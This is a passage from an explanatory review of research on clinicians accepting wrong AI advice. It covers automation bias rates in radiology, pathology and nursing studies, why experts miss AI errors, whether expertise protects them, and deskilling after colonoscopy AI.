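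Nobody in this experiment diagnosed the cases without advice, so we cannot tell how many of the errors the advice caused. A 2023 pilot study of lung cancer detection, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, measured radiologists' errors both with and without AI. Without AI, they missed 2.7% of the abnormal chest X-rays. When the AI wrongly indicated that an X-ray was normal, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the study presented the AI's results, so the wrong advice accounted for almost all of those misses. When the AI wrongly indicated that an X-ray was abnormal, the radiologists raised false alarms on 80.5% to 86.0% of normal X-rays. They had raised false alarms on 51.4% without AI, so the wrong advice accounted for about 29 to 35 percentage points.

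Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan measured the effect of a more realistic kind of error, in which a systematically biased model repeats the same mistake. Their trial, published in *JAMA* in December 2023, used written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital physicians, reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. Each clinician saw six AI predictions, three of them from a biased model, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site.

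AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians were right 73% of the time on two cases without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy to 75.9%, or 77.4% with explanations. The biased model without explanations lowered it to 61.7%, a loss of 11.3 points and about four times the gain from the standard model without explanations. Accuracy was 63.9% when the biased model included explanations, an improvement too small to rule out chance.

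### Pathologists and the 25% line

The most detailed recent measurement comes from pathology. Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA, a pathologist estimates what share of the cells in the sample are tumour cells, because the test can miss a mutation if there are too few. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, to make this estimate by eye for 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts assessed the same images again with an AI prediction on the screen, which gave 560 AI-supported assessments. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half the images. The predictions, including the wrong ones, came from a working AI model that was highly accurate on about half the images and often well off on the rest.

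The researchers counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because 25% is the share required for direct DNA sequencing. Suppose the true share is 35%. A pathologist first estimates 30%, which is right. Two weeks later the AI shows 15%, and she settles on 20%. Her estimate is now below 25%, like the AI's, so the researchers would count this as automation bias.

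Participants changed their answer to agree with the AI in 67 of the 560 assessments. The change corrected an error in 29 of these, but in the other 38 participants replaced a right answer with the AI's wrong one. The researchers report this as an automation-bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560) and note that an older review of studies in other medical fields found rates between 6% and 11%.

The rate of harmful switches depends heavily on the denominator. The 38 harmful switches were 57% of all 67 switches, but that measures how well participants chose when to switch, not how often wrong advice persuaded them. The 560 assessments include all those in which the AI was right or the participant was wrong from the start, so a harmful switch was impossible. Relative self-reliance excludes these. A rough substitute for its denominator is the 234 assessments in which the AI's prediction was further from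 the truth than the participant's earlier estimate, which gives a rate of 16% (38 of 234). It is rough because a prediction can be closer to the truth and still fall on the wrong side of 25%.

Some of the 38 switches in Rosbach and colleagues' study may have had nothing to do with the AI. Participants gave their two answers two weeks apart, and people's estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, so some would have switched even if they had repeated the task without AI. The study had no group that did this. In the dermatology experiment, participants gave their second answer straight after the first, and unprompted changes were very rare. When the AI confirmed a correct answer, participants abandoned it in 6 of 2,853 decisions.

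Time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent. There were 19 in the 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 in the 280 without it. But the resulting errors were larger with the countdown, when the final estimate missed the true value by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it. The evidence for this difference is weak because each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely, and the researchers did not test the difference for significance.

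The evidence that participants relied on the AI more when hurried was stronger. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's prediction) to 1 (adopting it completely), the average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. However, a countdown on each image is an artificial form of pressure, since the pressure in a pathology department comes from the number of samples waiting.

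A count of switches also misses every case in which wrong advice changes an estimate without moving it across the 25% threshold. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the 234 assessments with the poorer advice. The model predicts the final estimate by adding 0.64 times the participant's earlier estimate, 0.30 times the AI's prediction and a small constant. If a pathologist first estimated 40% and the AI showed 10%, the model would predict a final estimate of about 31%. That is nine points closer to a bad prediction but still above 25%, so the case would not be counted in the 7%.

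The AI reduced the mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. A laboratory that checked only the average error would call the tool an improvement, even though harmful switches across the 25% line slightly outnumbered helpful ones. The excess of nine could easily be chance, but the laboratory would have to look at decisions near the line to find out.

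### Lower trust, same acceptance

Nurses and physicians accepted far more wrong advice in a small experiment that appeared in October 2026. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses recruited 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians through a paid online panel for *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026). Each participant read 21 short fictional cases, each with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, accepted or rejected the recommendation, and rated their trust in it. The researchers had made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong.

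Participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations, or half, and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones, or 16.5%. These figures count 50 missing answers as rejections. All 50 came from the group that had 45 seconds per case. Without the missing answers, participants accepted 51.7% of wrong recommendations and rejected 13.1% of correct ones.

On average, the clinicians trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale after adjustment for other factors. They were also more willing to accept correct advice (83.5%) than wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart to some degree, but they often accepted recommendations they doubted. Gaube and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 2021, when radiologists rated advice as poorer if they thought it came from an AI but did no better at resisting it. A hospital therefore can't assume that staff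 who say they are wary of a tool will catch its errors.

The experiment began with four correct AI recommendations, and 28 of the 68 participants accepted the first wrong one. Participants had good reason to be suspicious, because after each case they learned whether the AI had been right, and they gained or lost points according to whether they had judged it correctly. Over the whole experiment, the AI was wrong more often than right.

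Choudhury and colleagues did not ask participants for an unaided answer, so the 50% may include some who would have reached the same wrong conclusion alone. They also did not check participants' credentials. Registered nurses do not normally make independent diagnoses in primary care, but the researchers say the task tested how people evaluate AI recommendations, not how well they diagnose. They call their findings preliminary.

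### Why the figures differ so much

Choudhury and colleagues contrast their result with the dermatologists' strong self-reliance and suggest that specialists working on images in their own field may behave differently from nurses judging written cases. They may be right, but the difference between the two groups is smaller when both are measured the same way. The table below also includes Chanda and colleagues' language-model study.

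| Study | Share of AI advice that was wrong | Wrong final answers under wrong advice | Correct first answers given up | Harmful switches among all AI-supported decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues, radiologists | 25% | About 50% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Gaube and colleagues, other physicians | 25% | About 62% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Jabbour and colleagues, no explanations | Half from a biased model | 38% | Not measured | Not measured |
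| Küper and colleagues | 21% | 56% | 14% | 1.5% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | Not available | 35% | 2.3% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | About half well off | Not available | Roughly 16% | 6.8% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 52% | 50% | Not measured | Not measured |

When the AI's advice was wrong, the dermatologists in the slider experiment gave a wrong final answer slightly more often than the nurses and physicians in the pilot accepted the advice. The dermatologists still appear resistant to wrong advice, because in 543 of their 625 final errors their first answer had also been wrong. The nurses' results can't be separated in this way, so they may have been just as resistant as the dermatologists when they knew the answer, or much less so.

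Real differences remain, such as the gap between 14% and 35% in two studies that both recorded the participant's answer immediately before showing the AI's. The form of the advice may be one reason. A position on a slider gives a dermatologist no reasoning to assess, while a language model gives a written answer with sources. The tasks and the accuracy of the tools also differed, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

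Whether clinicians answer before they see the advice probably matters. People who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, which would protect them from wrong advice but also stop them from accepting corrections, as happened with the slider. Most hospital software shows the AI's output from the start, as did the 2021 chest X-ray experiment and a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that the radiologists' accuracy in the mammography experiment fell steeply when the suggested category was wrong.

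Errors also vary in how convincing they are. In the chest X-ray experiment, wrong advice did the most damage in cases where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss them. On one easier case, physicians did fairly well whatever the advice. An experimenter who places errors at random will include some that any specialist would reject, but a real tool may fail on the same ambiguous images that confuse its users. An audit that inserts only obvious errors would therefore overstate how many real errors a department's reviewers catch.

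### Missing evidence

All of these experiments took place on a screen with no patient waiting, which is typical of the field. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 121 reported a favourable result, but most measured success at the moment of decision, for example by accuracy or reading time, and few followed the consequences for patients. Even among the 26 studies of treatment decisions, only four used clinical outcomes such as asthma attacks or deaths.

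The harm from following wrong AI advice depends partly on whether anyone catches the error in time. Another test may contradict a false alarm before anyone treats the patient, while a missed bleed may go unnoticed until the patient deteriorates. Two groups of clinicians who accept the same share of wrong advice could therefore cause very different amounts of harm. The experiments can't measure how many errors a second clinician would catch later.

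Of the 57 studies in the review that measured trust, 41 asked participants to rate their own trust, 17 observed behaviour, and 6 checked whether trust matched the AI's actual correctness. The last two groups are more useful for judging oversight, because trust predicted rejection poorly in the nurse-dominant pilot. Of all 140 studies in the review, 88 covered diagnostic interpretation and only 11 covered administrative and documentation work, so a clinic that wants to know how often its nurses would send a draft reply with a missing warning has much less evidence to draw on than a radiology department.

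Long-term studies are also scarce. A participant who judges 20 or 24 images in one sitting is still getting used to the tool, whereas a radiologist who has used it for two years may have learned where it fails or may have stopped looking closely. Strong and colleagues call for studies that follow clinicians in their ordinary work over time, and for measurements of reliance under varying error rates and time pressure.

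These experiments use high error rates so that participants see enough errors to study. If a tool were wrong on 1 case in 100, only about one in five participants who judged 24 cases would see an error. But whether a tool helps depends partly on how often it is wrong. In Jabbour's figures without explanations, the standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the biased model lowered it by 11.3, so the tool would reduce average accuracy if the bias affected more than about one patient in five. A hospital would need to know how often its own tool is wrong to use this calculation.

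When errors are rare, clinicians may also respond to them differently than they did in the experiments. If a tool were wrong 1% of the time and the dermatologists still abandoned a correct answer in 14.4% of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted it, their figures would imply about seven harmful switches in 10,000 decisions. Clinicians who had not seen the tool fail in months might abandon correct answers much more often.

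## Why do attentive experts miss AI errors?

Psychologists studied missed automation errors in pilots and process-control operators long before hospitals used AI, and most explanations of why clinicians miss AI errors come from that work. Researchers have tested only some of these explanations in medicine. The right remedy depends on which explanation applies, since a break will help a tired radiologist but not one who has learned over two years that her tool is nearly always right.

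### Attention moves to other work

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on automation complacency and automation bias and proposed that attention is central to both. In the studies they reviewed, complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. The automated task usually needs no intervention, so people attend to the manual ones. A radiologist might do the same if the emergency department keeps phoning while she reads head CTs. Complacency affected experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not remove it.

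Most of this evidence comes from outside medicine. *Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) applies the attention model to clinicians and describes complacency as partly "learned carelessness", but it reports no new experiment.

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), the closest medical test, analysed how 120 medical students in their last two years prescribed drugs for fictional patients. One drug on each patient's list was dangerous for that patient, and students could look up any drug in a built-in reference. The software correctly warned them about the dangerous drug in some scenarios, missed it and flagged a harmless one in others, and was switched off in the rest. The researchers told the students that the software could be wrong and to believe the reference if the two conflicted.

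The students still checked less when they had the software. In scenarios where they opened the reference, they spent 34% of their time on it without the software, 26.6% when the software was wrong and 18.2% when it was right. Fewer of them opened the entry for the dangerous drug when the software failed to flag it than when the software was off.

Opening the right entry made errors less likely but did not prevent them. With incorrect software, 46% of participants missed the dangerous drug despite opening the entry that explained the danger. Without any software, the figure was 35%, and much of this failure is therefore unrelated to automation. Qualified specialists also overlook things in plain view. *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction* describes an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung nodules in a CT scan where researchers had placed a picture of a gorilla, and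 83% of them did not report the gorilla. They had no AI tool, so the result is about expert search in general.

### How rarity hides errors

A nurse who reviews 20 outputs a day from a tool that is wrong 1% of the time will see one error every five working days on average, and more than a third of her weeks will contain no errors. She knows about the errors she catches, but when she accepts one, the case is processed like the correct ones and usually nobody tells her.

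Her impression of the tool therefore depends on how well she checks it. If she catches half the errors, she notices one every ten working days, and the tool seems right 99.5% of the time. If she relaxes and catches only one in ten, she notices an error every 50 working days, and the tool seems right 99.9% of the time. Checking less makes the tool seem more accurate, which gives her a reason to check even less.

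AHRQ, the US agency for health-care quality research, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant over time if an AI tool rarely errs. Psychologists call this a vigilance decrement, and they have mostly measured it in single laboratory sessions in which people watch a display for an occasional signal. Such sessions are too short to test whether vigilance declines over months of clinical use. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. It summarizes earlier research on automation, so it can't show how much each condition matters in a radiology department.

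Rarity also makes errors easier to miss, even for people who are not tired. In laboratory search tasks, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. There is some indirect support for this in medicine. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites work by Heudel and colleagues, who report that automation bias is particularly pronounced in ambiguous cases and in those with rare conditions. A rare condition is only a rough stand-in for a rare AI error, because a tool can also make a rare error about a common disease.

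Deferring to a very accurate tool can also be sensible. Suppose a radiologist is right on 90% of scans and her tool on 99%, both answer only "bleed" or "no bleed", and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 scans, they would disagree on 108, and the tool would be right on 99 of those. If she always deferred, she would be right in 11 out of 12 disagreements but catch none of the tool's errors. To catch its errors in the other nine, she would need something in the scan or the patient's history that distinguishes those cases from the 99 in which the tool was right.

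The same AI tool can make one kind of error often and another rarely. *ESR Essentials*, from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, gives the example of a cleared algorithm that looks for unsuspected blood clots in the lungs. It detects 94% of clots and correctly passes 95% of scans without one. If 3% of patients have a clot, then among 1,000 scans the algorithm flags about 28 of the 30 patients with clots and about 49 patients without. Most flags (63%) are therefore false alarms, and a radiologist who checks them is often reminded to be sceptical. The two missed clots are among the 923 scans without a flag. A radiologist who assumes that these scans are clear would be wrong only about once in 500 scans, so she has little chance to learn that she shouldn't. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine indicates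 that a case is normal, and the rarity of such misses may be one reason.

### The pull of the first answer

People's judgements tend to stay close to the first answer they encounter, an effect called anchoring. After trying an AI decision-support system, one physician interviewed for *Nothing works without the doctor* said its prediction "immediately gives me a direction in which I think". Many other physicians preferred to make their own full assessment first and then use the system's recommendation to question that assessment.

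Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, can add to the effect. AHRQ notes that a clinician may scrutinise an AI output less thoroughly if it matches her suspicion. If a radiologist already expects a bleed because the patient fell, an AI mark on the scan may stop her from considering that the marked spot could be calcium.

Anchoring is hard to distinguish from deliberate use of advice. When the pathologists who estimated tumour cells moved towards a poor AI prediction, they may have been anchored, or they may have decided to average their estimate with the AI's because they thought the tool was good. Even people who form their own view first can make mistakes when they combine their evidence with the AI's.

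Experts sometimes miss an AI error because the case is hard for them too. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, pathologists working with AI missed a diagnosis 35 times, and the model was also wrong in 19 of those instances. All 19 came from only six cases, in which the slides had artefacts, awkward cuts or a misleadingly normal surface above the cancer. In four of the six, pathologists found the cancer when they reviewed without AI, so the AI's answer probably misled them. In the other two, they might have missed the cancer whatever the AI's answer.

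### When checking costs as much as doing the task

If checking an output takes as long as doing the task unaided, the tool saves time only for people who don't check. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies published between 1983 and 2015, six of them in health care, and rated how complex it was to verify the automation's output in each task. They found that automation bias also occurred in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis rather than monitoring, when the output was complex to verify. The prevailing view had been that the bias arises only when people do several things at once. Few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition, so the pattern is only suggestive.

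Some AI errors take more work to check for than others. A radiologist can check a marked bleed by looking at one spot and its surroundings. To check that the tool has missed nothing, she has to read the entire scan, as she would without the tool. Missed findings can therefore take the most work to look for even when they are the rarest errors.

Some checks need information that isn't on the screen. Janhonen and colleagues describe a patient who can't walk even on level ground and lives in a building with stairs at the entrance and more inside. A discharge-planning algorithm with no record of the stairs might send him home for physiotherapy. An insurer's reviewer would have to phone the ward or the family to learn about them. Janhonen and colleagues also argue that if nobody could assess the factors behind a recommendation in a reasonable clinical time, the tool has replaced the clinician's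 decision, even if its vendor calls it decision support.

If the nurse with 20 outputs a day takes two minutes to check each one, she spends 40 minutes a day on checks, or three hours and 20 minutes for each error she encounters. That may be well worth it if the error could kill someone, but she loses the time every day and sees a benefit about once a week at best.

Direct experimental evidence on the effort of checking is mixed. The prescribing experiment included simple scenarios with three drugs to prescribe and complex ones with eight and more facts about the patient. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an earlier paper on the experiment, found that complexity had no effect on errors from automation bias. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera found that students spent a smaller share of their time on the reference in complex scenarios (19.5%, against 33.6% in simple ones), but were no less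 likely to open the entry for the dangerous drug.

They also cite a separate analysis of the experiment, which found that students who missed the dangerous drug had a lower mental load than those who caught it. This is hard to reconcile with overload causing the errors, and fits better with students doing less work because the software seemed to have done it. However, the experiment didn't fully test whether the effort of checking matters, because the complex scenarios had more drugs to check but each drug's entry was just as easy to open.

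Clinicians also accept wrong output even when it should be easy to check. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious diseases, cites a study of electrocardiograms (ECGs) that a machine had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% patients received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. Clinicians can usually see the tracing alongside the machine's interpretation, so the effort of finding the evidence probably doesn't explain these errors.

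### Is fluent text harder to check?

Errors in AI-written text are probably harder to catch than errors in a marked scan or a score. When an AI marks a bleed, the radiologist knows where to look, and a score is one number that she can compare with her own estimate. An AI-written summary of a patient's record may contain a dozen statements, each of which she would have to trace to a different entry. The writing style does not help her much either. A junior colleague who did not understand a case may write a clumsy note, but a language model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one.

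Reviewers may also have less in memory to check the text against. AHRQ mentions the generation effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they have produced it themselves. Clinicians who let an AI scribe write their notes may recall fewer details about the patient than if they had written the notes themselves. AHRQ presents this as a possibility, based on general research on memory.

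A good explanation can persuade as well as inform. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, the researcher Xu says that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, but for someone with less experience, the explanation "may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

Conversational AI can give clinicians false reassurance. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without it. With the AI, they felt more confident and less burdened, even in cases where they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

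That experiment compared conversational AI with no AI, so it doesn't show whether text is harder to check than a score. *Black Box Warning* argues that users easily overlook statements a language model has invented, but its clinical examples are mammogram categories, ECG readings and prescribing alerts. A direct test would show similar groups of reviewers the same error as a paragraph, a score or a marked image and count how many in each group caught it. Neither source describes such a test, so the claim that text is harder to check remains a plausible inference.

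### Do clinicians learn from a tool's mistakes?

If they did, experience would correct many of these problems. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 people who said they worked as physicians. They averaged 13.1 years of experience in the first experiment and 10.6 in the second.

Each physician saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a drug still under development. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician saw each patient's label before deciding, and learned immediately afterwards whether the patient had recovered. The labels were wrong, because both groups responded identically.

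In the first experiment, the drug worked moderately well in both groups. In the second, patients recovered just as often without it. After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
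| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

Physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the AI's "highly sensitive" label, and came to believe that it worked better in them. In the second experiment, physicians also believed that a useless drug worked. Physicians in the first experiment rated the reliability of the AI's classification at an average of 3.65 out of 5, where 3 was neutral. The second experiment did not include this rating. Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more, nor did those with a more positive attitude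 to AI in general.

The physicians changed the evidence they saw by following the labels. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 with "low sensitivity". At a recovery rate of 70%, she would have seen about 19 recoveries in the first group and 12 in the second. The rates were equal, but the larger number of recoveries seemed to support the AI. She also left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients did without the drug. In both experiments, the ratings for the "highly sensitive" group were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The physicians may have judged the drug by its successes without comparing treated patients with untreated ones.

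The first experiment is weaker evidence against the physicians than it appears. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, recovery rates could easily differ by 20 percentage points or more through chance. A physician who began by trusting the labels therefore couldn't have ruled out a real difference between the groups, even with perfect records. This excuse is weaker for the second experiment, because the physicians' ratings were so far above zero.

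Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to a classification may be reasonable when the disease is unfamiliar and no other information is available. Physicians also learn to follow validated protocols, and the researchers did not say whether this AI had been validated. No group worked without AI labels, so the experiments can't show that a label from an AI is more persuasive than any other. In the team's earlier experiments, members of the public followed wrong labels in much the same way, although the team had not described them as AI-based.

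Even so, these physicians had better opportunities to learn than most hospital reviewers because they saw the outcome of every case immediately. In a hospital, the outcome may arrive weeks later and go to a different doctor. If a tool rates a patient as low risk and nobody orders the test, there is no result to show that the tool was wrong. Immediate feedback was not enough in the online pilot with nurses and physicians either.

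Two other experiments suggest that clinicians don't easily notice when a tool has misled them. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis* reports that physicians were more likely to accept correct diagnostic suggestions than to reject incorrect ones. The order of correct and incorrect suggestions didn't affect how physicians treated later ones, so seeing a wrong suggestion early did not make them more cautious. Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 crossover study in which nearly half of the errors clinicians made while using AI were associated with its misleading effect. All the clinicians interviewed denied that the AI had misled them.

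Clinicians who sense a problem may blame themselves, because their confidence in their own judgement can fall faster than their trust in the AI. To learn how reliable a tool is, reviewers need to find out what happened in the cases where they accepted its output as well as those where they questioned it, and someone else usually has to collect those results.

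## Does clinical expertise protect against over-reliance, and does it last?

Specialists resist wrong AI advice better than beginners do, but they still follow much of it. Dratsch and colleagues showed this in 2023 by asking 27 radiologists to give each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard code for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. With each image, the radiologists saw a category supposedly suggested by a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

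*Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that each group categorised correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that even the most experienced group of radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. This group had practised for more than 15 years on average.

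When the suggestions were correct, the three groups were within three percentage points of each other, so a department would have trouble seeing the value of experience in its ordinary results. If a tool were wrong 1% of the time, these figures would imply an overall accuracy of 79.1% for the inexperienced radiologists and 81.9% for the very experienced ones, even though the very experienced group would correctly read more than twice as many of the cases the tool got wrong.

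The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to a breast clinic. The suggestions did not come from a working AI, their error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of tools in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The radiologists never read the mammograms without a suggestion, so it is unclear whether the experts did better under wrong advice because they were better at reading mammograms, more willing to reject a suggestion, or both.

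*Augmentation or erosion?* also describes a smaller eye-tracking experiment that did include unaided readings. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors. Still, these readers' ability to find most of the cancers unaided did not protect them from often missing cancers when the AI marked nothing.

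### Does experience predict who gains from AI?

A 2024 *Nature Medicine* study of 140 radiologists suggests that clinical expertise does not protect against over-reliance. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients, some with AI predictions and some without, and estimated the probability of 15 different abnormalities on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers measured how far each estimate was from a reference value. They counted any reduction in a radiologist's average error when using the AI as her gain.

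Individual results ranged from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 1.3, compared with unaided errors of 6 to 14 points. The researchers tried to predict these results from three characteristics: more than six years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, and previous use of AI tools. None of these predicted the results, alone or together. The radiologists with higher predicted gains in the combined model gained 0.07 points on average, and the others gained 0.09. Perfect predictions would have separated a half that gained 0.47 points from a half that lost 0.36.

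Unaided skill did not predict the gain from AI either. When the researchers measured skill and gain on the same cases, weaker radiologists seemed to gain more, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases. Regression to the mean can produce this pattern. A radiologist who misjudges a few X-rays through bad luck will probably do better when she rereads them with AI, even if the AI doesn't help, because she is unlikely to be as unlucky again. A hospital that gives an AI tool to its weakest readers and then sees them improve could therefore credit the tool with improvement it didn't cause.

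These findings are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues because Dratsch's table shows accuracy when advice is wrong, while the chest X-ray study averaged over all the AI's predictions, most of which were close to the truth. Predictions within 20 points of the reference value reduced radiologists' errors by 0.7 points on average, and predictions more than 80 points off increased them by 16.8. The first estimate rests on 176,130 data points and the second on 371, so resisting the worst predictions unusually well would barely have changed a radiologist's average.

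How the researchers grouped participants may also matter. In the mammography experiment, the inexperienced and moderately experienced groups did almost equally badly under wrong advice, and only the very experienced did noticeably better. A dividing line at six years groups a radiologist in her seventh year with one in her thirtieth, and could hide an advantage that takes 15 years to develop. Experience therefore seems to give partial protection against wrong advice, but it poorly predicts which radiologists will do better with a tool that is usually right.

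### Must a reviewer be able to do the task unaided?

In the chest X-ray study, radiologists who read well unaided also read well with the AI. With AI assistance, the average error was about 8 points in the group with the smallest unaided errors and about 15 in the group with the largest. A hospital that wants accurate final readings should therefore choose radiologists who read well without the AI.

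A reviewer needs to recognise the cases in which the tool is wrong, but she does not have to be more accurate than it overall. For head CTs, she has to tell calcium from blood in the scans where the tool confuses them. A test of her general accuracy would be a poor measure of this skill unless it included such scans.

A licence is a weak proxy for this ability. All 140 people in the chest X-ray study were radiologists, yet their unaided sensitivity, the share of abnormalities they found without AI, ranged from 20.0% to 92.7%. Chance probably explains some of the extreme values, but even the middle half of the group spanned about 15 percentage points.

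Seniority is not a much better measure of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed doctors who perform colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. Before any of them used AI, doctors with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations, compared with 28.3% for those with more than 1,000. The two groups saw somewhat different patients, and the less experienced doctors may have overestimated the size of polyps, but they may also have looked more carefully.

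The alternative is to test people directly. The chest X-ray study recommends measuring how each radiologist responds to the particular tool, on cases that represent the hospital's patients. For the head CT tool, a department could give each prospective reviewer old scans with confirmed diagnoses, some to read alone and some with the tool's output, including scans the tool had misread. The unaided readings would show whether the reviewer can read the scans correctly, and the aided readings of the misread scans would show whether she still does so when the tool is wrong. Nobody yet knows how well such a test would predict the number of errors a person catches in daily work.

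### Generalists, nurses and non-clinicians

Hospitals often want AI where no specialist is available, so the person reviewing its output may lack the expertise to produce it herself. In a 2021 chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, internists and emergency physicians made errors more often than radiologists after receiving inaccurate advice.

A generalist can still get good results with a good tool. *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* examined colonoscopies performed by a family physician and two general surgeons at a rural medical centre. After the centre introduced AI, the share of examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, rose from 30.1% to 35.8%. The family physician's rate rose from 30.4% to 37.2%, although chance could account for that. These figures don't measure whether the doctors would notice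 an adenoma that the AI had missed.

People without specialist skill can check things other than the interpretation of a scan. An emergency nurse who sees the head CT tool's output can check whether the scan belongs to the right patient, whether the patient is an adult (if the tool works only for adults), and whether a result of "no bleed" fits a man who is becoming harder to wake. She can then call a radiologist. She can't be expected to decide whether a bright spot is calcium, so her signature on the finding would not be a check on the interpretation.

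The same applies to text. A nurse who reviews a draft reply to a transplant patient can compare the doses with the record. But she may not know that the antibiotic clarithromycin raises the level of the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus, in which case she would not notice that the draft omits the warning. A clerk with no clinical training could check the name, the date and whether the reply answers the question. Hospitals can use all of these people as reviewers if they specify which errors each one should catch and assign the remaining checks to someone qualified to make them.

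### Colonoscopy before and after AI

A reviewer who passes an unaided test may still lose the ability once she works with AI every day. The best-known evidence for such deskilling is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI for finding polyps at the end of 2021. Because of a trial under way there, the AI was on for some dates and off for others, so the researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to allow the doctors time to get used to it.

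The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After they began using it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 examinations done without it (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

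The detection rate matters because patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But Budzyń and colleagues did not follow patients to see who developed cancer. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, going from 0.062 to 0.063 per examination.

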